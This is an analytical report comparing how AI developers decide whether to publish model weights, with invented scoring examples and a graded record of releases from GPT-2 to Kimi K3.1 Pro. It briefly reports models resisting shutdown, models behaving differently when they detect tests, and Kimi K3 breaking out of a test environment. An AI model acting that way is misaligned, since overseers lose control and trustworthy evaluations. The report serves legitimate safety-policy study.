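The written record for L3 weights is the policy's most useful form of accountability. Yicai Global describes it as traceable, so someone investigating a harmful release could later find out what the committee knew and why it approved the model. But DeepSeek keeps the record, and the reports include no promise to publish it, show it to an outside reviewer, or announce which level a model received. If DeepSeek published the weights of a model that seemed to be at the frontier, outsiders could not tell how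 large a margin the committee had found.

Secrecy would also make it hard to judge a decision to withhold weights. DeepSeek sells API access, and Inc. Russia points out that keeping its best models closed could make business customers more dependent on its cloud service. The company might therefore have a commercial reason to find the margin too small. It also has a strong reason to find the margin large enough, since people who want to run a model on their own machines can turn to Alibaba or Moonshot AI. 刘 doubts more generally that AI companies will keep safety promises that conflict with their commercial interests.

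Outsiders can test the models after release. In Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, argued for more independent assessment. The article also noted that open-weight models give researchers more opportunities for scrutiny than closed ones. Fangcun tested DeepSeek's model without funding or special access from DeepSeek. Such tests could embarrass DeepSeek if it misjudged a model, but it can't recall weights it has already released.

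DeepSeek has not named any model that it has withheld under the policy, according to Exame and Inc. Russia. The policy is only days old, so this doesn't suggest that the company will ignore it. The first test will come when DeepSeek has a model at the frontier in one of the four areas and has to explain, at least internally, why the weights are safe to publish.

### Liang Wenfeng's promise of openness

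By contrast, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors at a meeting in July 2026 that open source was an unshakeable principle and that the company would open even its most powerful models, according to Russian retellings quoted by aif.ru. He reportedly also said he saw no advantage in closed models and asked what good it did ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to keep its model closed. His words have been translated at least once, so their exact tone is uncertain.

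If the account is right, the company's December policy contradicts his July position that openness is unconditional for the strongest models, because it places the strictest conditions on those models. The releases could still be the same under either position if the committee finds a sufficient margin every time.

DeepSeek presents the policy as consistent with its past. It says that it remains committed to open weights, that it doesn't regard openness as a risk in itself, and that the document does not mean it is closing any model. It argues that open weights help research, economic innovation and society's defences. Its earlier guide, *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, also described the company as following an open-source approach.

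### China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

In September 2026, the Chinese standards committee TC260 published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Actualno reports that this was the first version to warn that the most powerful models can bypass their safeguards and resist shutdown. DeepSeek lists loss of control among its four risks, which fits that warning.

Actualno calls the policy a direct result of the change in Chinese thinking that the framework reflects. The timing makes some influence plausible but doesn't prove it. Chinese models had also begun to carry out long tasks on their own, Concordia AI had just published its shutdown tests, and Alibaba and Tencent had released models with reduced hacking abilities. The document that ChinaTechNews names as a source for DeepSeek's red lines is Concordia's, not TC260's similarly titled one.

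TC260's framework, as Actualno describes it, also differs in purpose: it warns the whole industry about a type of risk, while DeepSeek's policy sets the terms on which one company may publish a particular model. Actualno does not mention any requirement in the framework for developers to train a dangerous copy, seek approval or withhold weights. It adds that Chinese regulation has mostly covered public online services within the country, and that companies treated weights on international platforms as research tools.

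This leaves a lot up to each developer. According to Actualno, the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies and found that the companies had published safety test results for only 3.6 percent of them, or about 31. DeepSeek's policy is unusually specific by comparison, even though it doesn't include a fine-tuning test.

The Chinese government may not always let companies decide whether to release weights. Meinhardt and Nong (2025) write in *Beyond DeepSeek* that official support has contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open-weight models but is not guaranteed to continue. If Beijing decided to control releases, it could use DeepSeek's existing three levels to sort models, but it would still have to decide whether a company's own tests were enough.

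## How the decision rules differ

Meta publishes the weights of some models and keeps others on its own servers. In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (current version 7 April 2026), Meta commits to training a copy of a model in the relevant dangerous fields before publishing the weights, to estimate the upper limit of what the model can do. The reports on DeepSeek's policy don't mention such a commitment.

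### Meta's release thresholds

Meta begins with the catastrophes it wants to prevent, in three areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. For each catastrophe, it writes threat scenarios that describe how the catastrophe could happen. In one, a small group with low or moderate skill learns to carry out complex laboratory work. Testers estimate how much the model would help if it had no safeguards, and Meta then assigns the model one of three levels.

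A model is "moderate or lower" if it could not contribute substantially to any scenario, meaning it would not be a material factor in the outcome. Meta may deploy such a model. A model is High if deploying it could contribute substantially to a scenario, and Meta may then proceed only with safeguards it has shown to reduce the risk to moderate or lower. A model is Critical if merely continuing to develop it could contribute substantially to a scenario, or if releasing it could "uniquely enable" one and Meta can't reduce that risk under the planned form of release.

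A model's level can therefore depend on the release plan. Suppose a model would make a new kind of attack possible, but filters on Meta's servers would reliably block it. The model would be rated High if Meta hosted it, but Critical if Meta planned to publish the weights, because the filters would then offer no protection.

Meta sets a numerical threshold for cybersecurity. Testers start with simple hacking exercises and give the model ten attempts at each. If it solves at least 75 percent of the exercises in any category, Meta rates it provisionally High and won't deploy it until it has gone through harder tests. Otherwise the model is rated Moderate or lower, and testing can stop. One result that would confirm the High rating is breaking into a simulated corporate network from start to finish without setting off an alarm. If Meta plans to publish the weights, it also runs the tests on fine-tuned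 copies of the model.

Meta names Cybench as an example of a simple test. The preview of Mistral Large 4 solved 93 percent of Cybench, so under Meta's rule it would have been provisionally rated High and its release blocked until the harder tests were done.

The first version of the framework, from February 2025, had the rule "Do not release" for High models. Its main standard was "uniquely enable", so a model had to be more dangerous to reach that level. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version more rigorous. That is true of the standard for reaching High, but the consequence of reaching it is now milder.

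For open weights, the effect of the change depends on which safeguards Meta accepts. Meta says it will test safeguards on published weights against attackers who can train the model further. Taken seriously, this commitment rules out publishing almost any High model. But Meta's numerical example for biology doesn't test safeguards against further training. It requires at least 80 percent refusals or safe answers on a set of hazardous questions, and 40 percent under a typical range of attacks, so a model could pass and still lose its refusals after an afternoon of fine-tuning.

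Meta's Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who works under that officer, set the level and decide on deployment. Meta publishes a partly redacted preparedness report with each release, which includes test results, comparisons with similar models and the reasons for the decision. If Meta hosts a model first and publishes the weights later, it must update the report. The EU Code is less clear about whether a developer must update its report in that case.

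Meta applied the framework to a hosted model in July. According to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), Meta could not rule out a High risk level in cybersecurity and in chemistry and biology before safeguards, but found that several layers of safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower. On 15 October, Meta published the weights of an 816-billion-parameter version of Muse Spark, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. To follow its own rule, Meta needed evidence that the open version stayed below High after training in the dangerous fields, or that its built-in safeguards survived such training. CNA doesn't mention a risk level for the open version.

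### The rules side by side

The table compares Meta's rule with the others. The OpenAI row describes how the company applied its framework to gpt-oss, and the Thinking Machines and Mistral rows are based on what those companies have said about particular releases. The United States has no row because federal law doesn't require a developer to justify publishing weights.

| Rule | Result compared with | Fine-tuning tested? | Who decides | What is published | After a bad result |
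|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High threshold, using o3 as a guide, then other open models | Yes, in biology and cybersecurity | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Methods and scores, but few thresholds | No release without safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk |
| Thinking Machines | Existing open models | Only to suppress refusals, as far as reported | The company, with no named body | A summary without scores for the altered copies | Not yet specified |
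| Mistral | No stated release threshold | None reported | The company, with no named body | Scores for the shipped model | Not specified |
| DeepSeek | Best open and closed models, then a red line | None reported, but filters are off | Ethics committee for L2 and L3 weights | A policy summary, with no reported promise to publish results | No L3 weights without a sufficient margin |
| Meta | Threat scenarios | Yes, before any weights are published | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | A report with results and reasons, partly redacted | No deployment unless safeguards reduce risk to moderate or lower |
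| EU Code | The company's own risk tiers, plus a margin | Given as an example of elicitation | The company | Full report to the AI Office, and a public summary if necessary | No release until the risk is acceptable |

In every row, the developer makes the final decision about its own model. Meta and OpenAI commit most clearly to fine-tuning, but the Code gives an outside authority the best chance of seeing the full result.

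### One invented model under four rules

Suppose a developer tests a model on a scale of dangerous capability from 0 to 100. All the numbers are invented:

- the model scores 55 as shipped
- after worst-case fine-tuning it scores 68, plus or minus 4
- the unacceptable level is 75
- the best open-weight model scores 66
- the best closed model scores 80

Under an absolute rule, the developer compares 68 with the limit of 75. The top of the range, 72, is also below the limit, so the developer may publish the weights. OpenAI's High threshold and Meta's levels work roughly like this, although neither company reduces them to a single number.

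Under a marginal rule, the developer compares 68 with 66. The gain is 2 points, but the true figure could be anywhere from a loss of 2 to a gain of 6, so the decision depends on the burden of proof. If the rule allows release unless the tests demonstrate an increase, the developer publishes. If the developer has to show that the increase is below 5 points, it holds the weights back, because the gain could be as high as 6. These figures leave out the error in the other model's score. If that error is also 4 points and independent of the first, the range for the gain widens to about −4 to 8.

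The gain also disappears if the rival's 66 is only its score as released. If fine-tuning would raise that score to 72, the new model is 4 points behind.

DeepSeek's rule puts the model in L2, because 68 is above the best open model's score and below the best closed model's. The committee would have to approve the weights after a red-line analysis. But the bottom of the range, 64, falls in L1, where DeepSeek doesn't require that approval.

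Under a safety-margin rule, the developer checks whether the 3-point gap between 72 and 75 is large enough. It would release the model if it required a margin of 2 points, but not if it required 5. The EU Code and DeepSeek's rule for L3 models both work this way.

If the range is a 95 percent confidence interval and the errors follow a normal distribution, a margin of 3 points above the top of the range leaves only about a 3 in 10,000 chance that this copy's true score is above 75. But that calculation covers only random error in testing this copy. An attacker might make a better one, so the margin may still be too small.

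### How small steps add up

The marginal rule has a further problem when developers use it repeatedly. Suppose five models come out one after another, and each scores 2 points more than the best open model at the time:

| Release | Score after fine-tuning | Gain over previous best | Gain over original 66 | Distance below 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 70 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 72 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
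| 4 | 74 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| 5 | 76 | 2 | 10 | −1 |

Each developer can truthfully say that its model added only 2 points, which is less than the testing error. But the five releases together raised the baseline from 66 to 76, which is past the limit. This could happen even if each release came from a different company and no company did anything that looked reckless.

A developer using an absolute rule withholds the fifth release. If the error is still 4 points, a developer that applies the limit to the top of the error range withholds the third, because its true score could be 76. A developer that also requires a 3-point margin above the range publishes only the first.

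DeepSeek's red-line analysis should also catch the fifth model. But once another company has published a model that scores 76, a DeepSeek model scoring 75.5 would be below the open frontier and so in L1. Although it would be over the limit, it would no longer need the committee's approval, and only the ordinary safety assessment could stop its release.

Meta's framework is ambiguous about whether earlier releases raise the baseline. In its cyberattack scenarios, Meta asks whether an attack becomes much cheaper or faster than it would be without frontier AI, so earlier releases don't raise it. But Meta defines an uplift study, an experiment that measures how much a model helps people, as a comparison with a control group that can use existing AI models. By the fifth release, that group would have a model scoring 74, and the study might show almost no difference. Meta could fix this by adding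 a control group with no AI, or with only the models available on a set date.

Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold for release. This would help, but someone also has to track that trend across companies, and an outside body such as the AI Office or CAISI is better placed to do so than any one developer.

### When equal models are already available

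Developers can reasonably argue that withholding a model that scores 76 won't stop an attacker if another model with the same score is already available to download. The developer that withholds its model loses users without making anyone much safer. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous.

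The reply holds only if the existing model is equivalent in practice, for example about as easy to run and as dangerous after fine-tuning. Meta says it may consider costs and other barriers to misuse, such as access to computing power. That is sensible as long as Meta also considers whether a new model lowers those barriers.

The best closed model in the example scores 80, but it isn't equivalent for this purpose because an attacker can't retrain it in private.

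The reply also fails if the equal model doesn't exist yet. A developer may expect a rival to publish something similar soon, but waiting still gives defenders more time. Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the closed frontier by six months to a year. If a developer held back a model that would otherwise have closed that gap, defenders might get several more months to patch software or improve the screening of DNA orders. That benefit is modest, but it can be worth having if the danger is severe.

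Most importantly, the reply can't justify releasing the first model to cross the limit, because no earlier model equals it. In the table, the fifth developer could cite only a model at 74.

### Why a result ages

A fine-tuning score measures what testers could do with a model on a particular date, but attackers' methods keep improving. Better scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan and use tools, can raise the score. A newer model can write training examples for the older model or do the parts of a task that the older model does badly.

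Meta uses the tools and scaffolding in the "current ecosystem" to prepare the model for testing. It gives AI agents computing up to the model's limit or the point where more stops helping, and checks transcripts for failures that would be easy to fix. This is a good way to find the upper limit of the model's capabilities on the day of the test, but an attacker two years later will have different tools.

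Defences can also become outdated. Tse and colleagues cite work showing that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples can defeat the best methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge. If a developer had relied on such a method to keep its model's score at 68, that score would no longer be valid once the weakness was discovered.

Tse and colleagues want developers to test again after any material change to a model's training, tools, agentic abilities or form of release. For a hosted model, the developer usually controls these changes and can wait for the new result. Once the weights are published, other people make these changes without telling anyone, and a new test can only warn defenders and inform the next release.

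The margin therefore has to allow not just for random error, but also for attackers who are better than the testers, later tools, and models that behave differently when they detect a test. Continuing the invented example, suppose the developer adds 3 points for better attackers and 3 for future tools, which raises its best estimate from 68 to 74. Adding the 4 points of testing error takes the top of the range to 78, so the model no longer looks safe under the absolute rule.

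It is harder to say how long the margin has to last. If new tools added a point every four months, they would use up the 3 points between 72 and 75 in a year. The margin would matter much less once people could download a stronger model, but a developer that counted on this would be relying on somebody else to publish a more dangerous one. None of the rules in the comparison table specifies how large the margin must be or how long it must last.

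The limit of 75 can also change, because Tse and colleagues tie it partly to how well society can withstand misuse. Faster patching or better biosecurity could make a score of 76 tolerable, which is a good argument for delaying a doubtful release.

### Proposals for common standards

The easiest proposal to adopt is to specify which attacker a test assumes. Zhang wants developers to fill in an attacker profile from shared tiers before they test. The profiles come from a master's project at Tsinghua University. In the invented example, the score of 68 might describe what a professional team could achieve, while a group with a developer's own resources could reach 76. A reader who saw only the 68 would not know that the second group could push the model over the limit.

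Published weights reach every kind of attacker at once, as Tse and colleagues stress, so a developer could make its model look safe by naming a weak one. Attacker profiles are therefore better used to state whom the estimate leaves out. They take little work to write, and Meta already distinguishes small groups with limited skill from well-resourced experts in its biological scenarios. Imitating the strongest attacker on the list takes much more work.

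Tse and colleagues call worst-case fine-tuning a necessary step before releasing open weights, and they want auditors to have full access to the weights and the model's internal workings. Requiring the fine-tuning would cost more, because a small company may not have specialists in biology or hacking, and training a very large model takes a lot of hardware. Giving outsiders full access before release also creates another opportunity for theft.

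For the largest models, the cost objection is fairly weak. A company that has just trained one already has the hardware and training software, so an extra fine-tuning run should be a small part of its budget. Hiring experts and building good tests may cost more than the computing, but developers could share those costs. For smaller models, a developer could first test a refusal-suppressed variant and pay for training in a dangerous field only if the result came near the limit.

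Feasibility is the harder problem. A company can meet the requirement with a short, clumsy training run and report a reassuringly low score. Any rule would need to cover the quality of the attempt, including its data, tools, time and computing power. Meta promises to report much of this in its preparedness reports. Even an honest attempt may be inconclusive. Zhang notes that in February 2026, despite extensive tests, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic warned that it might soon be impossible to rule out the next threshold with existing methods.

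This is also a problem for the 2025 proposal by Özcan and colleagues that developers should open models in tiers, according to demonstrated safety. If tests can't demonstrate safety, a strict reading of the proposal would keep every powerful model closed, while a looser reading would return the decision to the developer's judgement.

Companies already use tiers with the same general form, but their thresholds differ. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 policies, including OpenAI's and Meta's, and finds that most set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and compare test results with them. OpenAI and Meta both have a level called High, but they define it differently.

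Tse and colleagues would decide how much testing a model needs by comparing it with the closed frontier. Models above the frontier would get the most intensive tests and an outside audit, models at the frontier would get standard tests, and models well below it would get lighter checks. This would spare small developers a lot of expense but let risk accumulate, as the marginal rule does. The invented model is 12 points behind the best closed one and might qualify for lighter checks, even though it is 7 points from the unacceptable level. A tier based on distance from that level would suit it better.

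Developers and governments would then have to agree on the level, which Tse and colleagues leave to holistic judgement. Agreement on test methods would be easier to reach and useful by itself. If companies ran the same tests with comparable effort and published the scores, outsiders could apply their own limits.

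## Whether test findings have delayed or changed a launch

Several developers now have rules against publishing a model's weights after a bad test result. In the best-documented cases since 2019, no worst-case fine-tuning result clearly stopped a developer from publishing weights. Developers have delayed releases, altered models and withheld weights, often citing safety, but the link to a particular result is always weak or missing.

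### What would count as evidence

To show that a fine-tuning result changed a launch, one would need:

- a dated change in the timing of the release, in the model, or in the terms on which people could get it
- a safety reason that the developer gave for the change
- a link to a worst-case fine-tuning result, and not just to safety testing in general

The link between test findings and a launch decision is the hardest to establish, because testing takes time whatever the results. A developer that sets aside three weeks for tests will release the model three weeks later than it otherwise would, even if every result is good. A result mattered only if a different result would have led to a different decision. Outsiders could infer this if the developer extended the wait after the tests ended, retrained the model to remove something the testers found, or published a threshold that the model had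 exceeded.

A developer's stated reason for a delay also needs checking, because safety is a more flattering explanation than a shortage of processors or a disappointing model. But a delay can have both commercial and safety reasons, so finding one doesn't rule out the other.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that generates text, in February 2019. It released the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, that month but withheld the larger ones because it feared people would use them for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the 1.5-billion version in November.

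Meanwhile, terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist texts. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that the researchers could get the fine-tuned models to write propaganda for these ideologies.

This was an early form of worst-case fine-tuning, and it showed that the misuse was possible. OpenAI published the largest version anyway. It had seen no strong evidence that people were misusing the smaller versions, and the largest seemed only slightly more persuasive. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people gave the largest version's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down. Two researchers outside OpenAI had published their own model of the same size in August, so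 withholding the largest GPT-2 would have achieved less.

OpenAI changed its release of GPT-2 on a known date and for a stated safety reason, but the fine-tuning results didn't cause the change. OpenAI had chosen a staged release before it had the Middlebury results, and it still released the last stage after seeing them. Releasing the last stage was probably reasonable, because the feared harm was propaganda and spam rather than mass casualties, and extremists could already have fine-tuned the smaller versions.

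### The waits for gpt-oss, Inkling-Small and Mistral Large 4

The second gpt-oss delay, in July 2025, is a better candidate, because OpenAI gave a safety reason and ran malicious fine-tuning tests before the release. But Altman never said that a result had worried him. The delay lasted 25 days, which was also long enough to include the 14 business days that OpenAI allowed for acting on reviewers' recommendations. Most likely, OpenAI waited for the tests to finish and then released the model because it was satisfied with the results.

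段 relays a competing explanation in *中國AI新創月之暗面推新模型「Kimi K2」 開源高效低價挑戰GPT與Claude*, that GPT-5 was taking up much of OpenAI's engineering capacity. GPT-5 came out two days after gpt-oss, so the company was busy. But it was just as busy when it planned to launch gpt-oss in mid-July, so this doesn't explain well why it changed its mind at the last moment. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 on the day Altman announced the delay, and a strong new rival might have made OpenAI want a better model, though nothing OpenAI has published suggests that it held gpt-oss back to improve it.

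The evidence is weaker for Inkling-Small. Thinking Machines had planned the 15-day wait, reported a reassuring result at the end of it, and used the time to improve the model's coding.

Mistral had also announced its wait for Large 4 in advance, and it has reported no fine-tuning test. It did change its guardrails in response to a safety finding during the preview, but that finding came from customers' traffic, and the new guardrails may exist only on Mistral's API.

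### Kimi K3 and the government tests

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 as a hosted model and promised the weights by 27 July. British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, examined its hacking ability between those dates. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the weights as still to come, so the agencies seem to have had results before anyone could download the model.

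K3 completed a simulated attack on a network, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, and scored 32 percent on a test where the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. But on 41 tasks involving flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, it never ran code of its own choosing. The most capable models in the comparison did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. The agencies could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, so their overall estimate was quite uncertain.

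They also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations, though this matters less for a model that is about to be released for download.

Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, as Willison noted that day in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). It had a commercial reason to keep to its release date. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that K3 was so popular that Moonshot ran short of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscriptions within three days. Once the weights were public, other companies could run the model for the customers Moonshot couldn't serve.

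Moonshot released K3 on schedule even though outside testers had found that it had real hacking ability and ineffective safeguards. The company could have argued that K3 was well behind the best closed models, and the V8 results would have supported that. It would have been harder to argue that K3 added nothing to what open-weight models could do, because it had beaten GLM-5.2.

### Hacking data and Kimi K3.1 Pro

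Three months later, Moonshot did change a model before publishing it. On 24 October it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, an upgrade of K3, and said it had removed hacking material from the training. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot found this material in the text it used midway through training and in its reinforcement learning tasks, removed it from both, and kept the general coding material.

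According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot said it took precautions in training K3.1 Pro because it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81 percent, while a similar version trained without the precautions scored 90.5 percent. K3.1 Pro therefore failed twice as often as that version, but it still did better than K3. Nobody outside Moonshot has verified the scores.

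Whether the cut kept K3.1 Pro behind the frontier depends on the test and on which models count. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reproduces Moonshot's comparison with other models:

| Model | Moonshot's internal test | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5 | not given | not given |
| K3.1 Pro | 81.0 | 74.7 | 20.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 | 85.7 | not given | not given |
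| GLM-5.3 (open weights) | 57.1 | 54.4 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | not given | 91.0 | 34.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | not given | 100 | 42.4 |

On the internal test, the cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's model to below it. On ExploitBench and ExploitGym, K3.1 Pro remained well ahead of GLM-5.3 but behind the closed models. Moonshot seems to use "absolute frontier" to mean the best model of any kind, open or closed. That is a looser standard than OpenAI applied to gpt-oss, when it asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

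K3.1 Pro is the strongest case so far because it has a dated release of an altered model, a stated safety reason, and a measurement of the effect. However, the reports don't describe a worst-case fine-tuning test to see how much of the lost ability would come back with further training.

It also isn't clear whether the 90.5 percent score led Moonshot to make the cuts. If Moonshot built that version first and was alarmed by the score, a test finding did change the model. But Moonshot may have already decided on the cuts and built that version only to measure how well they worked. This seems more likely, because The News International traces the cuts to what Moonshot found in its training data.

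Still, the score is relevant to the worst case. Moonshot has shown that a model much like this one can reach 90.5 percent if its training includes hacking material, so an attacker who retrains the public weights might recover much of the difference. Retraining would be expensive. The weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, so few people can even run the model on their own machines, though a well-funded group could.

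Moonshot published the K3.1 Pro weights 12 days after the launch, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). It had taken 11 days to publish the weights for K3, which had no announced cuts. A gap of that length looks like Moonshot's normal practice, so the timing adds no evidence that test findings affected the release.

### Export controls and Moonshot's stock market listing

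On 16 October, eight days before the K3.1 Pro launch, China's commerce ministry published draft export controls on 40 technologies. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to discover vulnerabilities. Language models that officials consider "world-leading" could also face limits on use abroad. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, present the changes at Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba as following this proposal. The proposal is not yet in force, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026).

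The draft is unlikely to have prompted the cuts to K3.1 Pro. Moonshot would have needed to remove the data, train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and test it in eight days. It must have decided on the cuts earlier, though it may have heard about the draft in advance. Z.AI had carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft. Some Chinese developers were therefore already being more careful.

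Moonshot also has financial reasons for caution. It is worth about $50 billion and plans to list its shares in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *月之暗面发布K3模型首个重大升级 降低网络攻击能力*. A major attack using its weights would bring bad publicity just as it prepares to sell shares. DeepSeek got this kind of publicity in October, when the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used one of its models against organisations in 14 countries.

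The cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills also seem to have done little harm to its coding ability. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the company's claim that the model rivals the top American ones at coding. It scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5.

People who download K3.1 Pro get a model with reduced hacking ability, whatever Moonshot's motives were. But the case is weak evidence of what Moonshot would do if the safer model were also a much worse product.

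### Tencent's Hy4 and Alibaba's Qwen

Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November and said it had limited the model's cybersecurity training material to "defensive" content. It filtered out exploit development, reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished code) and penetration testing, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. The company said it recognised the potential risks of advanced cyber and biological capabilities.

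The reports give no score for a version of Hy4 trained without the filter, so it's hard to tell how much ability Tencent removed. They also mention no test result that prompted the filtering. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, told an event in Hong Kong that month that models "will reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm". His use of the future tense suggests that Tencent filtered the data as a precaution, rather than because Hy4 or an earlier model had failed a test.

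A week earlier, Mistral had done almost the opposite, publishing a model it had trained to be better at defensive cybersecurity. Defenders use penetration testing and reverse engineering, so Tencent's filter makes its model less useful to them too. Neither company has published a fine-tuning test to support its choice.

Alibaba went further than either, unveiling the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights, so people can't download the full version. This is a big change in release terms for a company whose models are among the most downloaded in the world, but Ding and Anderson don't report Alibaba giving a safety reason for it.

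The export draft is a more plausible explanation here than for Moonshot, because a company can decide within a day not to upload a file. If Alibaba thinks officials might call its best model world-leading, publishing the weights on an American website would be a legal risk. Alibaba also sells access to its models and can charge more for one that customers can't get elsewhere. Either reason would be enough to withhold the weights, even without a worrying test result.

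In July, Alibaba introduced a preview of Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, and promised to release it with open weights, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. If this is the flagship it later kept closed, Alibaba broke a public commitment and owes its users an explanation. Otherwise, the promise may still stand.

### Meta's Muse Spark

Meta's case has the reverse order, with the hosted Muse Spark 1.1 in July and an open version of Muse Spark in October. Under Meta's policy, a worst-case fine-tuning result should exist for the open version. That result might have led Meta to spend the three months between releases removing dangerous capabilities, or to publish a weaker version because a stronger one failed. Meta may also have just wanted to sell a hosted model for a while before giving one away. It gave no reason for the gap, which is consistent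 with any of these explanations.

Meta's preparedness report on the open version could compare the score after fine-tuning with the hosted model's score. This would show whether Meta had to weaken the model before publishing it.

### The graded record

| Case | Dated change | Developer's safety reason | Link to a worst-case fine-tuning result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Four sizes over nine months | Yes | Weak: a bad result came during the staging and did not stop it |
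| gpt-oss (2025) | Launch postponed, for 25 days in the end | Yes | Weak: the delay allowed more tests, but no bad result is known |
| Inkling-Small (2026) | Planned 15-day wait | Yes | None shown: the reported result was reassuring |
| Mistral Large 4 (2026) | Planned wait of about three weeks, then guardrail changes | Yes | None reported |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | None | None | None: the weights came out on schedule after outside tests |
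| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | Hacking data removed | Yes | None reported: Moonshot compared two ways of training |
| Hy4 (2026) | Hacking data removed | Yes | None reported |
| Qwen flagship (2026) | Weights withheld | None reported | None reported |
| Muse Spark (2026) | Hosted first, open version later | None reported | Unknown, though Meta's policy requires the test |

Moonshot and Tencent made the largest changes to their models but reported no worst-case fine-tuning tests. OpenAI ran the most thorough tests and released the model it had planned to release. One possible reason is that a company can decide early, on general grounds, to remove hacking data, while a worst-case fine-tuning test comes near the end, when the model is almost finished and there is a launch date. A bad result is very hard to act on at that stage.

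### Findings after a release

A finding that comes after the weights are public can still lead a developer to restrict access to its own copies or change its next model.

Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, is the clearest example of a change in access to a model. After its release, people discovered that it could generate child sexual abuse material. It was eventually taken off its main download page, but Transformer notes that it still circulates widely.

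A finding has more chance of affecting a later model. K3.1 Pro may be an example, since government agencies had criticised K3 in July. K3 also broke out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, although it did not try to attack other companies' websites. But Moonshot's reported explanation doesn't mention these tests, and its remedy was to reduce the model's knowledge of hacking, whereas the agencies had criticised K3's safeguards. Reducing that knowledge is the better remedy for open weights, because someone who downloads the model can't switch it off.

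Leaving data out of training isn't a permanent safeguard, though. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA sequences, left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms so that the model would be of little use for designing them. After the release, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, trained a copy on viruses that infect humans and found that it regained a limited part of the missing ability. On one task involving the virus that causes COVID-19, the copy scored 0.6 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Even so, this was an adversarial fine-tuning test of a safeguard much like the ones Moonshot and Tencent used, and the developers could have run it before they published the weights.

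Fangcun's Li Xiaojian told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material from training was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness", but not perfect. That assessment seems fair. A test like the one on Evo 2 would show how well the removal works for a particular model.

### Cancelled releases and missing tests

The public record probably undercounts the launches that test findings changed or stopped, because a company that gets a very bad result has little reason to announce it. It can shelve the model or publish a smaller one instead, and nobody outside the company will know. Even under the EU Code of Practice, a company may never have to file a Model Report for a model it drops before launch.

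Suppose ten companies each run a worst-case fine-tuning test. Seven get good results and publish their weights. Two get bad results and drop models they had never announced. The last gets a bad result after announcing a release date, delays the release for a month to retrain the model, and says only that it needed more time for safety tests. The tests changed three of the ten decisions, but an outsider would see only eight releases, one of them delayed for vague reasons, and might conclude that the tests had hardly any effect.

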